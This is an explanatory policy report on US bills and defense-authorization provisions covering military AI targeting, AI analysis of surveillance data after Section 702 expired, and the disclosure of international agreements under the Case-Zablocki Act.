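
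| Bill and sponsors | Main duty | Notable detail |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons, Reed) | Test and certify AI-enabled autonomous weapons | Sorts AI by how much human judgment it needs |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | Name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements | Covers semi-autonomous weapons too |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Obey three prohibitions | The secretary can waive one of them |
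| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Get senior approval for high-consequence AI and notify Congress | Names target recommendation as high-consequence |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Design and test weapons so that people stay in control | Requires records of targeting decisions |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (Kelly, Cotton) | Study how AI affects troops' skills and performance | Sets no limit on use |

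Nearly all the bills require some form of human control, but Just Security found that none fully defines it. Kelly's bill comes closest, because it would require commanders or operators to understand the situation in which they use a weapon, helped by training and the weapon's design. Schiff's would require operators to judge whether a system's outputs comply with US and international law. Neither bill specifies how much time a reviewer needs to do this.

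Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would give the people responsible for a decision access to the information they need to understand a significant recommendation, but only "to the extent technically feasible." That qualification might excuse the Pentagon from most of the duty when the recommendation comes from a language model whose reasoning nobody can trace.

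Most of the bills also require testing. Schiff's bill is the most demanding because it requires tests with a realistic civilian presence, whichever purchasing process the Pentagon uses. The Coons-Reed and Gillibrand bills require rigorous or realistic tests but set no minimum score, so an official could still approve a model that identified only 60 percent of tanks in testing.

Three of the bills would create records that barely exist today or that the public has no evidence of. Kelly's would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions. Schiff's would set up collections of reports on incidents and system failures, and Gillibrand's would require logs good enough for "oversight, investigation, and after-action review." Such logs might have let the military find out whether Maven helped select the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

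Collecting reports of system failures would be less useful in a case like Barakat's in Syria, where, by his account, there was no technical failure. Just Security notes that few of the bills specifically require records of civilian harm or of people relying too much on a system.

### Slotkin's error-rate test

Slotkin's bill would prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons, prohibit certain surveillance inside the United States, and prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision. The secretary of defense could waive only the last prohibition, and only in "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security. The Pentagon would also have to show that the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained people performing similar functions.

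That is the clearest performance standard in the six bills. It would also require the Pentagon to measure how often its own people make mistakes. But it is only a condition for a waiver, so neither Maven nor an autonomous weapon that already had appropriate human supervision would have to meet it.

The comparison depends heavily on what counts as an error. A weapon might miss fewer enemy vehicles than a person but attack more civilian ones, and a combined error rate could hide the difference. Test conditions matter too, as Maven's early results in snow suggest.

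Even a fair comparison would not account for volume. Suppose trained staff assess 100 targets a day and wrongly approve five. A machine with the same 5 percent error rate that assesses 1,000 a day would wrongly approve 50. It would pass Slotkin's test but cause ten times as many mistaken attacks. Limiting the expected number of mistakes as well as their rate would address this, but the Pentagon would then need a reliable estimate of how many targets it would strike.

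### Gillibrand's approval and delayed notice

Gillibrand's bill is the only one of the six with an explicit approval requirement for AI that recommends targets. Its high-consequence category would cover any AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, "including intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations." A Pentagon official at least as senior as an undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to determine in writing that the application met the bill's requirements. These include testing, legal review, a list of known limitations, and training.

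The Pentagon would normally have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-consequence AI. The notice would describe the mission, the test results, the safeguards and the people accountable for decisions. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security," the secretary could instead notify the committees up to 48 hours after deployment, with a statement explaining why.

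This exception delays the notice, but both the notice and the written approval are still required. At the pace of the war with Iran, US forces could strike more than 1,000 targets in two days, before the committees knew that a new kind of AI was involved.

The word "category" creates a larger gap. US forces have for years used AI to help find targets, so the Pentagon could argue that it has already deployed that category for the first time. The bill has no explicit rule for systems already in use when it becomes law. A clearer version would require approval of existing systems by a fixed date and a new notice whenever the Pentagon substantially changes one.

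Gillibrand's bill would ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions for purposes such as stopping sudden attacks on bases or crewed ships. Weapons within an exception would still need a certification to Congress 30 days before forces received them. The Pentagon could field any other autonomous weapon only if Congress enacted a joint resolution naming the system and its mission, and that authorization would expire after three years. To prevent indefinite delay, the bill would release the resolution from committee after 20 days and limit Senate debate to ten hours.

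Under this procedure, a weapon stays banned if Congress does nothing, whereas under the War Powers Resolution, Congress usually has to override a veto to stop a president. An uncrewed boat that returned fire on its own would probably need a resolution from Congress, because the exception for defending ships covers only those with people on board. Directive 3000.09 might let the same boat enter service without senior review.

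Under the Coons-Reed bill, by contrast, a busy or divided Congress would let an exemption stand by staying silent. The bill exempts several kinds of weapons from its legal and review requirements. These include continuously supervised weapons that the secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, provided that Congress receives notice and does not object.

### The Senate and House drafts for fiscal 2027

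The Senate committee based its text largely on the Coons-Reed bill and added substantial parts of Kelly's. According to Arms Control Today, the Republican majority accepted the language in the committee's draft, which also encouraged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Republican support made the provisions far more likely to become law than if they had remained in six separate bills, five of them from the minority party.

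Section 1647 of that draft covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. It would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." They would have to be able to supervise, stop or intervene in the system's use of force, understand the circumstances in which they use it, and ensure that it complies with the law. The Pentagon would have to sort systems into two tiers by risk and assign each tier a level of human judgment. It would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

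The section would write Directive 3000.09's review process into law, so a president could no longer remove it by ordering a new directive. It also includes Slotkin's three prohibitions but not her waiver. On nuclear weapons, it would ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate one but still allow AI to help choose targets, which Gillibrand's bill forbids.

Section 1653 would require regulations that keep every use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command and allow no weapon to eliminate human responsibility for its use. US policy already holds commanders responsible, so the section would help most if the regulations required someone to name the responsible person before an attack, as Schiff's bill does, so that investigators did not have to identify that person afterward.

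The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would check that systems work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The administration's budget request would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepted that cut, testing could be poor even under a demanding statutory requirement.

The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon. Section 1502 would create a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. It would identify, track, analyze and fix problems in development, testing, purchasing or use, MeriTalk reported. Section 1524 would order an update of Directive 3000.09 to cover human responsibility, auditing, testing, training and the ability to intervene.

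Both House provisions appeared in an earlier House Armed Services subcommittee draft, in which the policy update came right after a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. House members were trying to speed up adoption and improve oversight in the same bill. That is a reasonable aim, but section 1524 would let the Pentagon write most of the standards Congress would later use to judge it. The Pentagon could also loosen those standards afterward, and under current law it would have 30 days to tell the committees.

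The House section is better in one respect, because it would extend the updated policy to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, which accurately describes Maven. Section 1647 also covers AI used in targeting, but its definition of human responsibility refers to "the use of force by the system," and Maven does not use force. Pentagon lawyers would have to decide what stopping the use of force means for software that only gives advice.

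### What happened to these provisions in December

The House passed its bill on July 22, 2026. The full Senate did not pass its own bill, because Democrats blocked debate on July 14, partly over Trump's military actions against Iran. The motion to begin debate needed 60 votes and failed, 50 to 46. Negotiators therefore worked from the House-passed bill and a Senate bill that only a committee had approved.

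On December 8, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, released the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated language the same day. News reports differed on whether the two chambers had reached a deal. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) described the House text as a compromise Rogers had worked out with Senate negotiators. Cole's *Competing defense bills emerge* (2026) reported that the chambers had introduced different versions after failing to agree.

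Both accounts may be partly right, because negotiators can settle most of a bill and still disagree about a few parts. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, also treats the House text as final. But the House and Senate must pass identical language before the president can sign the bill, so the House text may still change if the Senate's differs.

According to the first reports, negotiators dropped provisions that would have limited the war with Iran and renamed the Defense Department the Department of War, although Republicans in both chambers had voted for the new name. The reports do not make clear whether sections 1647, 1653, 1502 and 1524 survived, in whole or in part. Section numbers alone are not a reliable way to check, because the two House sections have already been renumbered from 1501 and 1513 in the subcommittee's draft.

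The House text includes other provisions on autonomy, with titles that refer to "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels and to standards for autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. Another section concerns the deputy directors of the Pentagon's test office and access to its annual reports. The titles show continued interest in fielding autonomous systems, but not what human control the bill requires.

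### Does any provision reach target nomination?

Just Security concludes that the bills mostly concern autonomous weapons and the final decision, and don't fully cover AI's use in the earlier stages of targeting. This description fits the bills as a group, but it needs qualifying for some of them.

Gillibrand's bill clearly covers target recommendation, and section 1524 of the House draft covers it through a policy that the Pentagon would write. Section 1647 probably covers it too, at least by requiring a record of the data and logic behind target selection. But if "selection" meant only a commander's choice of a target, the record could omit the hundreds of possible targets that software had ranked lower or left out.

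If Maven did recommend the school that was struck in Minab, Gillibrand's bill would have required a senior official to document the AI's known limitations and approve that use of it beforehand. The official might have identified outdated databases as a danger, but the bill would not have required anyone to check the record for this building. A requirement to check the age of the intelligence before each strike would address that mistake more directly, but none of the bills appears to include one.

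None of the six bills and neither draft of the defense act appears to limit the pace of strikes. Airwars counted 17,000 targets that US and Israeli forces struck in Iran over 40 days, an average of 425 a day. Just Security cautions that nobody can definitively attribute that pace to AI, though US commanders have said that AI tools let them act faster.

Some provisions might limit pace indirectly. Gillibrand's bill would require the people in charge to have the "practical ability" to pause or override a system. An officer with 20 seconds per target arguably lacks that ability, though a commander could reply that the officer is free to press a stop button. Without a minimum review time, a maximum workload or a duty to record how often reviewers reject recommendations, it would be hard to show whether the officer had the practical ability to intervene.

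The Kelly-Cotton bill could eventually supply some of the missing evidence. It would require the Pentagon to identify the jobs in which AI most affects human performance and the conditions under which it improves or weakens people's abilities. The Senate draft included a version focused on whether troops keep essential skills. If the Pentagon tested reviewers under realistic workloads, Congress could base a limit on the results, though the study itself would not slow a campaign already under way.

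### Would statutory limits slow the forces or go out of date?

Opponents of detailed laws raise a serious concern about speed. A ship's crew can't wait for an undersecretary to approve its response while a missile approaches, and an enemy may adapt faster than officials can grant a new approval. In NSPM-11, the White House similarly blamed bureaucracy for delaying AI.

Most of the proposed duties apply when the military develops or first deploys a system, not each time it fires. Gillibrand's bill also exempts many defensive weapons from its ban and allows late notice in an emergency. These features address the missile example fairly well but are less convincing for software that changes every few weeks. Requiring senior approval for each update could leave troops with an older, less accurate model, but if no update needed approval, the system in use might be very different from the one officials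 approved.

The bill's treatment of ordinary guided weapons is a clearer example of excessive delay. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from its ban but requires a certification to Congress for every exempted system. Read literally, this requirement would cover missiles that home in on a target chosen by a person, which militaries have used for decades. Congress could fix this by removing such weapons from the certification requirement and keeping the approval rule for software that recommends targets.

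The argument that laws date quickly is strongest for laws that refer to a particular technology. A statute written in 2017 for Maven's image-recognition models might not have covered the language models now used alongside them. Gillibrand's phrase "target recommendation" should last longer because it describes what the software does, whether the software is a chatbot or some later invention. Congress can also correct a definition in the defense authorization act it passes every year.

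Leaving everything flexible also carries a risk. The 2024 framework was easy to adapt, which also meant that Trump could end it with one signature. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* therefore urges lawmakers to put robust safeguards in the fiscal 2027 act. Congress could workably fix the basic duties, such as testing, keeping records and notifying committees, while the Pentagon sets technical standards that it can revise. The Senate committee's draft roughly follows that approach, but it would be more useful for overseeing Maven if it defined human responsibility for software that recommends an attack as clearly as it does for weapons that carry one out.

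## What limits apply when AI searches surveillance data?

US surveillance law mostly controls how agencies obtain data, with fewer rules on what they do with it afterward. AI makes the biggest difference at that later stage, because software can search and combine more records than any team of analysts could read. No statute appears to require separate approval for searches done by a model instead of a person. Congress could have added such a rule in 2026, when Section 702, the main law on collecting foreigners' communications from US companies, came up for renewal, but it let the law expire in June without agreeing on a replacement.

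Four sets of rules cover most surveillance data. A legal check can apply when an agency collects data, searches it or uses a result, for example by putting someone on a watchlist.

| Rules | Check on collection | Check on searching | Check on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Usually a warrant inside the United States; almost nothing for foreigners abroad | Courts disagree | Mainly in criminal trials |
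| Section 702 | Yearly court approval of the program, not of each target | Court-approved rules, strictest for the FBI | Limits on keeping and sharing Americans' information |
| Executive Order 12333 | Executive branch rules, usually without a court | Internal procedures | Internal procedures, mostly about Americans' information |
| Purchased data | No court order | Agency policy | Agency policy |

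### The Fourth Amendment at home and abroad

Inside the United States, the Fourth Amendment normally requires investigators to get a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause, before they search a home or read someone's email. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they hand to a bank or phone company. This "third-party doctrine" lets the government obtain many records without a warrant, often the kind that software can analyze most easily.

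The Fourth Amendment gives much less protection to foreigners abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), US agents working with Mexican police searched a suspected drug trafficker's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a foreigner's property in another country when he had no voluntary attachment to the United States. Americans keep some protection abroad, though US courts reviewing searches there have tended to ask whether the search was reasonable rather than whether agents had a warrant.

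An agency can collect and analyze most communications between foreigners overseas without raising a Fourth Amendment question. Foreigners overseas are also the people most likely to be exposed to a military strike by a mistaken analysis.

### How Section 702 works

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains the procedure, which still governs surveillance that the court approved before the law expired:

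1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification containing rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the results.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually sits in secret, reviews the certification. It can approve the surveillance for up to a year or order the government to fix the rules.
3. Analysts choose targets, who must be foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad, and US companies hand over those people's communications. No judge reviews each target.
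4. "Minimization" rules limit how agencies keep and share what they learn about Americans.
5. Analysts search, or "query," the stored communications under rules that the court has checked against the Fourth Amendment.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimated that there were 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* stresses that Americans' messages enter the database only when a target is talking to or about an American. With that many targets, this could still happen very often.

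AI could influence the program as early as the choice of targets. The court approves the procedure for deciding whether someone is a foreigner abroad with useful information, but not each decision made under it. If software began proposing thousands of new targets within the approved procedure, the government might not need to ask the court again until the yearly review.

Section 702 differs most from the other regimes in having written rules for searches. A 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, requires an FBI supervisor or lawyer to approve in advance searches for Americans' communications. An FBI lawyer must also approve searches that use "batch job technology," which runs many search terms at once. This requirement is the closest the statute comes to a rule on AI-assisted searches, and it applies only to the FBI.

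The FBI's own count of searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The size of the drop suggests that internal approval discourages careless searches. But Goitein (2026), a surveillance law specialist at the Brennan Center, told Congress in January that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the real number might be much higher. In 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general had described how a filter in an FBI system let staff pull up a particular person's communications without the system recording a query.

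A similar problem could arise with AI. The statute defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications. If a government agent types an American's name into a search box, the approval rule clearly applies. If the agent instead asks a language model to read a set of messages and list the people who seem worth investigating, the agent hasn't entered anyone's name, though the answer may include Americans. The government might treat this as a query anyway, but the definition leaves room to argue that it isn't one.

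### Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs intelligence collection that FISA does not cover, most of it outside the United States. No court approves this collection in advance. Some of it is in bulk, meaning that an agency gathers communications without first choosing whose to collect. European courts have imposed conditions on similar programs.

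The order's checks come from the executive branch. Agencies follow procedures approved by the attorney general, which protect mainly Americans by limiting how agencies collect, keep and share information about them. In 2022, President Biden added a requirement that the collection of foreign communications be necessary and proportionate. AI searches of this data must follow the same procedures, but a president can change them without Congress, just as Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI.

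The end of Section 702 may have made the order more important for Americans abroad. Congress's research staff note that the neighboring sections of FISA also expired. One of them required the government to get a court order before targeting an American overseas for foreign intelligence. Until 2008, the attorney general could approve such surveillance under the executive order alone, and their expiry seems to permit that again.

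### Data from brokers

Agencies can also buy people's location and browsing records from brokers, who get them from phone apps and advertising networks and sell them to anyone who will pay. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant to buy or use commercial location data. The reasoning is that the Fourth Amendment restricts the government when it takes data but not when it buys data from a willing seller.

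In a 2024 framework, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) asked intelligence agencies to apply extra safeguards to sensitive commercial data. The framework limited how agencies could search and use the data, but as an executive policy it did not require a court order. That year the House passed a bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or other court order to demand, but the Senate never passed it.

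Purchased data is probably the easiest kind to use for screening a whole population. Section 702 collection starts with a target, while a broker's file can cover millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything. The main obstacle used to be analyzing such a file, but a language model connected to a database can now do much of that work for the price of the computing time.

### Lawful pieces, new results

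Suppose an agency has lawfully obtained three sets of records: phone location data for an American city, bought from a broker; emails that a Section 702 target sent to someone in that city; and a list of phone numbers collected by an overseas program. Software matches the records and produces a profile of one phone's owner that none of the sets contained. It shows that the phone is kept at a certain address at night, is taken to a mosque on Fridays and was near the house of the person who received the emails.

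Section 702's rules might restrict how the agency uses the emails, and internal procedures might restrict how it uses the rest. But the agency would not need a court's permission to create the profile. That gap existed before AI, since analysts have always compared files. It mattered less when a profile took an analyst a week, because an agency had to decide who was worth that much work. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in 2012, writing that the greatest protections of privacy had once been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical."

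### Is the analysis itself a search?

Some judges and scholars argue that combining records can be a search even if collecting each one was not, a view called the aggregation or mosaic theory. A federal appeals court in Washington adopted it in 2010, in a case where police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. The court reasoned that any stranger might see the car on one trip, but nobody would see a month of trips, which together reveal habits that a single trip does not. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012) on the narrower ground that police had physically attached the device to the car, though five justices expressed sympathy for the broader theory.

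*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) gave the theory its best support. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records, nearly 13,000 points, from his phone companies without a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that this was a search, even though the companies held the records. It emphasized how much such records reveal and how cheaply the government can look back through them.

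*Carpenter* concerned the government's demand for records, so it does not settle whether analyzing them is a search. A 2021 appeals court decision addressed that question more directly. Baltimore's police department had a company photograph the city from planes for up to 12 hours a day, with each person visible only as a dot. The court held that police conducted a search when they accessed the images, because they could work out people's identities and movements from the images taken together. If that reasoning is right, compiling the profile of the phone's owner could be a search too.

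The government argues that it needs no new permission to search information it already lawfully holds. CSIS's *Section 702* gives the example of tax returns, which the FBI can get from the tax authority without a warrant in a tax fraud case. It adds that the surveillance court has held four times that an FBI query is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania compares calling a query "warrantless" to calling a microwave oven "unlicensed", which is accurate even though no law requires a license.

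In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), however, a federal appeals court in New York held that a query of Section 702 data needs its own justification under the Fourth Amendment. A trial judge in the same case went further in a decision released in January 2025 and ruled that the FBI should have obtained a warrant for its searches. She still refused to exclude the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

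The tax example is also weaker than it looks, because a federal statute generally requires investigators of crimes unrelated to tax to get a judge's order before they can see a return, even though the government already has it. Congress can therefore require a check on how the government uses data it already holds, whether or not the Constitution requires one.

The government's argument is fairly strong for a single message that an agency collected lawfully and then read. It is less convincing for the profile, because the agency never collected the fact it wants to use. But the aggregation theory has a serious practical problem, because nobody has said how many records, over how many days, turn ordinary analysis into a search. An analyst therefore could not tell in advance when to stop and apply for a warrant. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court said it was not considering collection methods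 involving foreign affairs or national security. Even if courts fully accepted the theory, it would do little to protect foreigners abroad.

### How Section 702 expired

Congress has always given Section 702 an end date, and the 2024 law set it for April 2026. The Trump administration wanted an 18-month renewal without changes. Members of both parties objected, so Congress extended the law only to April 30, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*.

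On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal. ABC News (2026) reported that the bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and required written statements from the FBI for searches about Americans. It did not require a warrant for those searches, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Senate refused to take it up, and both chambers instead passed another short extension, which Trump signed the next day (White House's *Congressional Bill S. 4465 Signed into Law* (2026)).

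Congress did not pass a third extension. Seven Republicans joined Democrats to block one in the Senate on June 5, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House also failed to pass one on June 11, and members left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). The law expired on June 12.

The surveillance continued after the statute expired because a court approval remains valid until its own end date. The surveillance court reportedly gave a one-year approval in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. Companies must still comply, and they are still protected from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court enforced orders in 2008 after an earlier surveillance law expired.

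If Congress does nothing by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target whose communications it collects from US companies. To get one, it will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. It could hardly do that for 350,000 people, and many of them may not fit the definition.

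On June 6, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, both Republican committee chairs, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would have a strong legal basis for collection abroad. Its basis would be much weaker for collection inside the United States, because Congress made FISA's procedures the exclusive means for the electronic surveillance the law covers. A court might therefore put the order in Jackson's third category, where presidential power is at its lowest.

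### The dispute over renewal

In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

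That figure is good evidence that the collection is useful, but not that searches about Americans should be exempt from a warrant requirement, because the briefing could draw on the same collection even if the FBI needed a warrant to look up an American's name. The government's better argument is that an agent who suspects a foreign hacker is targeting an American company may need to search before there is enough evidence for a warrant, and the search might protect the company. A warrant rule would need exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent.

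Some lawmakers wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defense authorization act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and more than 25 other organizations wrote on November 12 that doing so without proper debate would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure." They asked Congress to require a court order for searches about Americans and to stop agencies from avoiding that requirement by buying the data. *EFF to Congress* (Guariglia, 2026) argues that surveillance is too important to be decided in a bill that Congress has to pass. The objection is reasonable, since a member who opposed the renewal would have to vote against the whole defense bill.

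The main proposals also do not address AI. One House bill, H.R. 8035, would restore Section 702 unchanged. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would require a warrant to search for Americans' communications and would narrow the range of companies that must assist. A warrant rule based on search terms would have the same weakness as the current approval rule, because a model can pick out an American without anyone searching for that person. Congress could avoid this by defining a query by its result, so that the rule applies whenever software shows an analyst an identifiable American's messages.

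### The Senate's ban and the intelligence act

The fiscal 2027 defense bill drafted by the Senate Armed Services Committee would restrict how the military uses AI, regardless of how it got the data. The draft follows Senator Slotkin's bill, which covers AI that monitors, tracks, profiles or targets people in the United States. Her bill would restrict such monitoring without an individualized legal basis, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate draft's wording is less specific than that of the competing Democratic bills.

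A requirement for an individualized basis would prevent an agency from screening a city to find suspicious people, because the agency would have no reason to suspect any particular person until the screening was over. This would be true even if the agency had bought the data legally. Such screening is close to the use that Anthropic refused to permit when the Pentagon wanted to remove contract limits on mass domestic surveillance.

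The ban would apply to the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, but not to the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, which are more likely to investigate people inside the country. It would also not protect foreigners abroad. A less specific text might let military lawyers argue that combining records for "analysis" is not monitoring anyone. Senator Elissa Slotkin took credit for the first guardrails on the department's use of AI but voted against the bill, partly because it did nothing about the war in Iran (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee*, 2026).

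Rules on searching data fit more naturally in the annual intelligence authorization act. The version that the House Intelligence Committee approved in July prioritized AI, open-source intelligence and oversight reforms, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). Open-source intelligence is information that anyone can find or buy, so a push to use more of it with AI makes rules on purchased data more urgent.

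It is unclear whether the ban or a renewal of Section 702 of FISA will become law with the defense bill that the U.S. House of Representatives received on December 8. The bill has nine divisions, including an intelligence authorization act and one for "other matters." None of their titles refers to FISA or domestic surveillance, but either measure could be a section within one of them. The Senate Armed Services Committee described the text it released on December 8 as a product of both earlier defense bills, including the one with the ban.

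### Who checks the searches

The executive branch has encouraged agencies to use more AI. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Trump's June memorandum directed the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies. The memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance does not cover analysis that no law forbids. Biden's more specific framework prohibited agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, but that prohibition ended with the rest of the framework.

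The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent five-seat agency with access to classified information, would normally examine how agencies apply such rules. In 2023, a majority of its members recommended that the surveillance court approve searches about Americans. In January 2025, Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving only one member. Without the three needed for a quorum, the board could not open new inquiries or issue official reports. A judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. It is unclear whether the board has since regained a quorum. In a year when Congress was debating Section 702, lawmakers may therefore have lacked independent findings on whether agencies had begun using AI to search data collected under it.

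### A hypothetical: screening 10 million people

Suppose an agency uses AI to screen the phone and travel records of 10 million people, 100 of whom are planning attacks. The system detects 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. These rates are invented, and they are far better than any published for a military targeting system.

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.99 = 99
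- Wrong flags: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

About one flag in 102 is correct, and the other 101 fall on innocent people. The agency could still truthfully advertise the system as 99.9 percent accurate.

An analyst who spent 20 minutes on each flag would need about 84 working weeks to review them all. At 20 seconds each, the pace one Israeli officer described, the review would take less than two weeks, but 20 seconds is too short to learn much about a person. A second screening with the same error rates would cut the wrong flags to about 10 and keep 98 of the planners if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If both systems treated frequent changes of phone as suspicious, they would wrongly flag many of the same people, and analysts would trust the remaining flags more than they should.

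A list like this can still be useful because it narrows 10 million people to about 10,000, and an agency could look more closely at those without harming most of them. The danger is that the agency will treat a flag as a conclusion. Just Security warns that AI mistakes can lead to closer monitoring, restrictions on movement, detention or targeting, and each further step is harder to reverse.

Putting all 10,099 people on a watchlist would be the easiest step to undo, because an official can delete a name in seconds. But someone has to discover the mistake first, and people on the list may not know why they were stopped at an airport. In a 2004 case that involved no AI, an FBI agent put one person on the no-fly list by filling in a form incorrectly. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, had to sue, and a court did not order the government to fully correct its records until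 2014.

Once an agency shares the list with an ally, it depends on that government to help correct mistakes. It can notify the ally that it has withdrawn a name, but it can't make the ally delete every copy or reverse past decisions. In 2002 US officials sent Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian inquiry later cleared him and found that the Americans had very likely relied on inaccurate information from Canadian police.

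A government can release and compensate a prisoner, as Canada compensated Arar, but it cannot give back the time or undo the abuse. A fatal strike cannot be reversed at all, and it may leave the error undiscovered because the person who could best have explained the suspicious phone records is dead.

US law does not require a judge's approval at any of these four steps when the person is a foreigner abroad. A court may have approved the program that collected the records, but possibly months earlier and without knowing whom the software would flag or what officials would do with the list.

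## Must Congress and the public be told when an algorithm shapes an international agreement?

No US statute appears to require officials to disclose that an algorithm shaped an international agreement. The main transparency law, the Case-Zablocki Act, requires the State Department to send Congress the text of each agreement and identify the president's legal authority to make it. Officials don't have to explain what facts or analysis persuaded them to sign. This lack of disclosure matters most when the United States shares watchlists or targeting intelligence, because an ally may act on a model's mistake. The Act also exempts many of these sharing arrangements.

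### Commitments without a treaty vote

Presidents make most binding US agreements as executive agreements, which can rest on an earlier treaty, a statute or the president's own powers under Article II. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has most often cited statutes as the legal authority in the reports it has published since late 2023. But it relied on Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and for the agreement that created the Board of Peace, an international body that President Trump set up.

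Non-binding instruments are easier still, because governments can conclude them quickly and usually end them at once. Yet they can carry great political weight, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. Hollis (2026) notes in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that 88 of the 311 commitments State reported between October 2023 and March 2025 were non-binding. Executive Functions' *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs* argues that these instruments face no real constitutional constraints and only weak statutory ones.

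### What the Case-Zablocki Act requires

Congress passed the Act in 1972 after a congressional subcommittee discovered military aid and base agreements that presidents had made without telling Congress. At first it covered only binding agreements, which State had to send to Congress within 60 days of their taking effect. An amendment passed in 2022 added significant non-binding instruments and shortened the deadlines. The U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* now sets out these steps:

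1. An agency must consult the secretary of state before it concludes a binding agreement. The Act does not require this for a non-binding instrument.
2. The agency must send State the text within 15 days of signing.
3. Every month, State must send Congress the texts that agencies finalized in the previous month, with a detailed description of the legal authority for each. The recipients are the leaders of both chambers and the two foreign affairs committees. State must also list the commitments that took effect that month.
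4. State must publish the text and legal authority, generally within 120 days of the commitment taking effect.

A non-binding instrument qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. But the Act excludes any non-binding instrument made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency, even if a committee leader requests it. Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can’t Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About*, cites legal scholars who learned through a lawsuit that the Defense Department alone had identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements.

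Some commitments go to Congress but not to the public. The State Department does not have to publish classified agreements, for example, or agreements on military operations and exercises.

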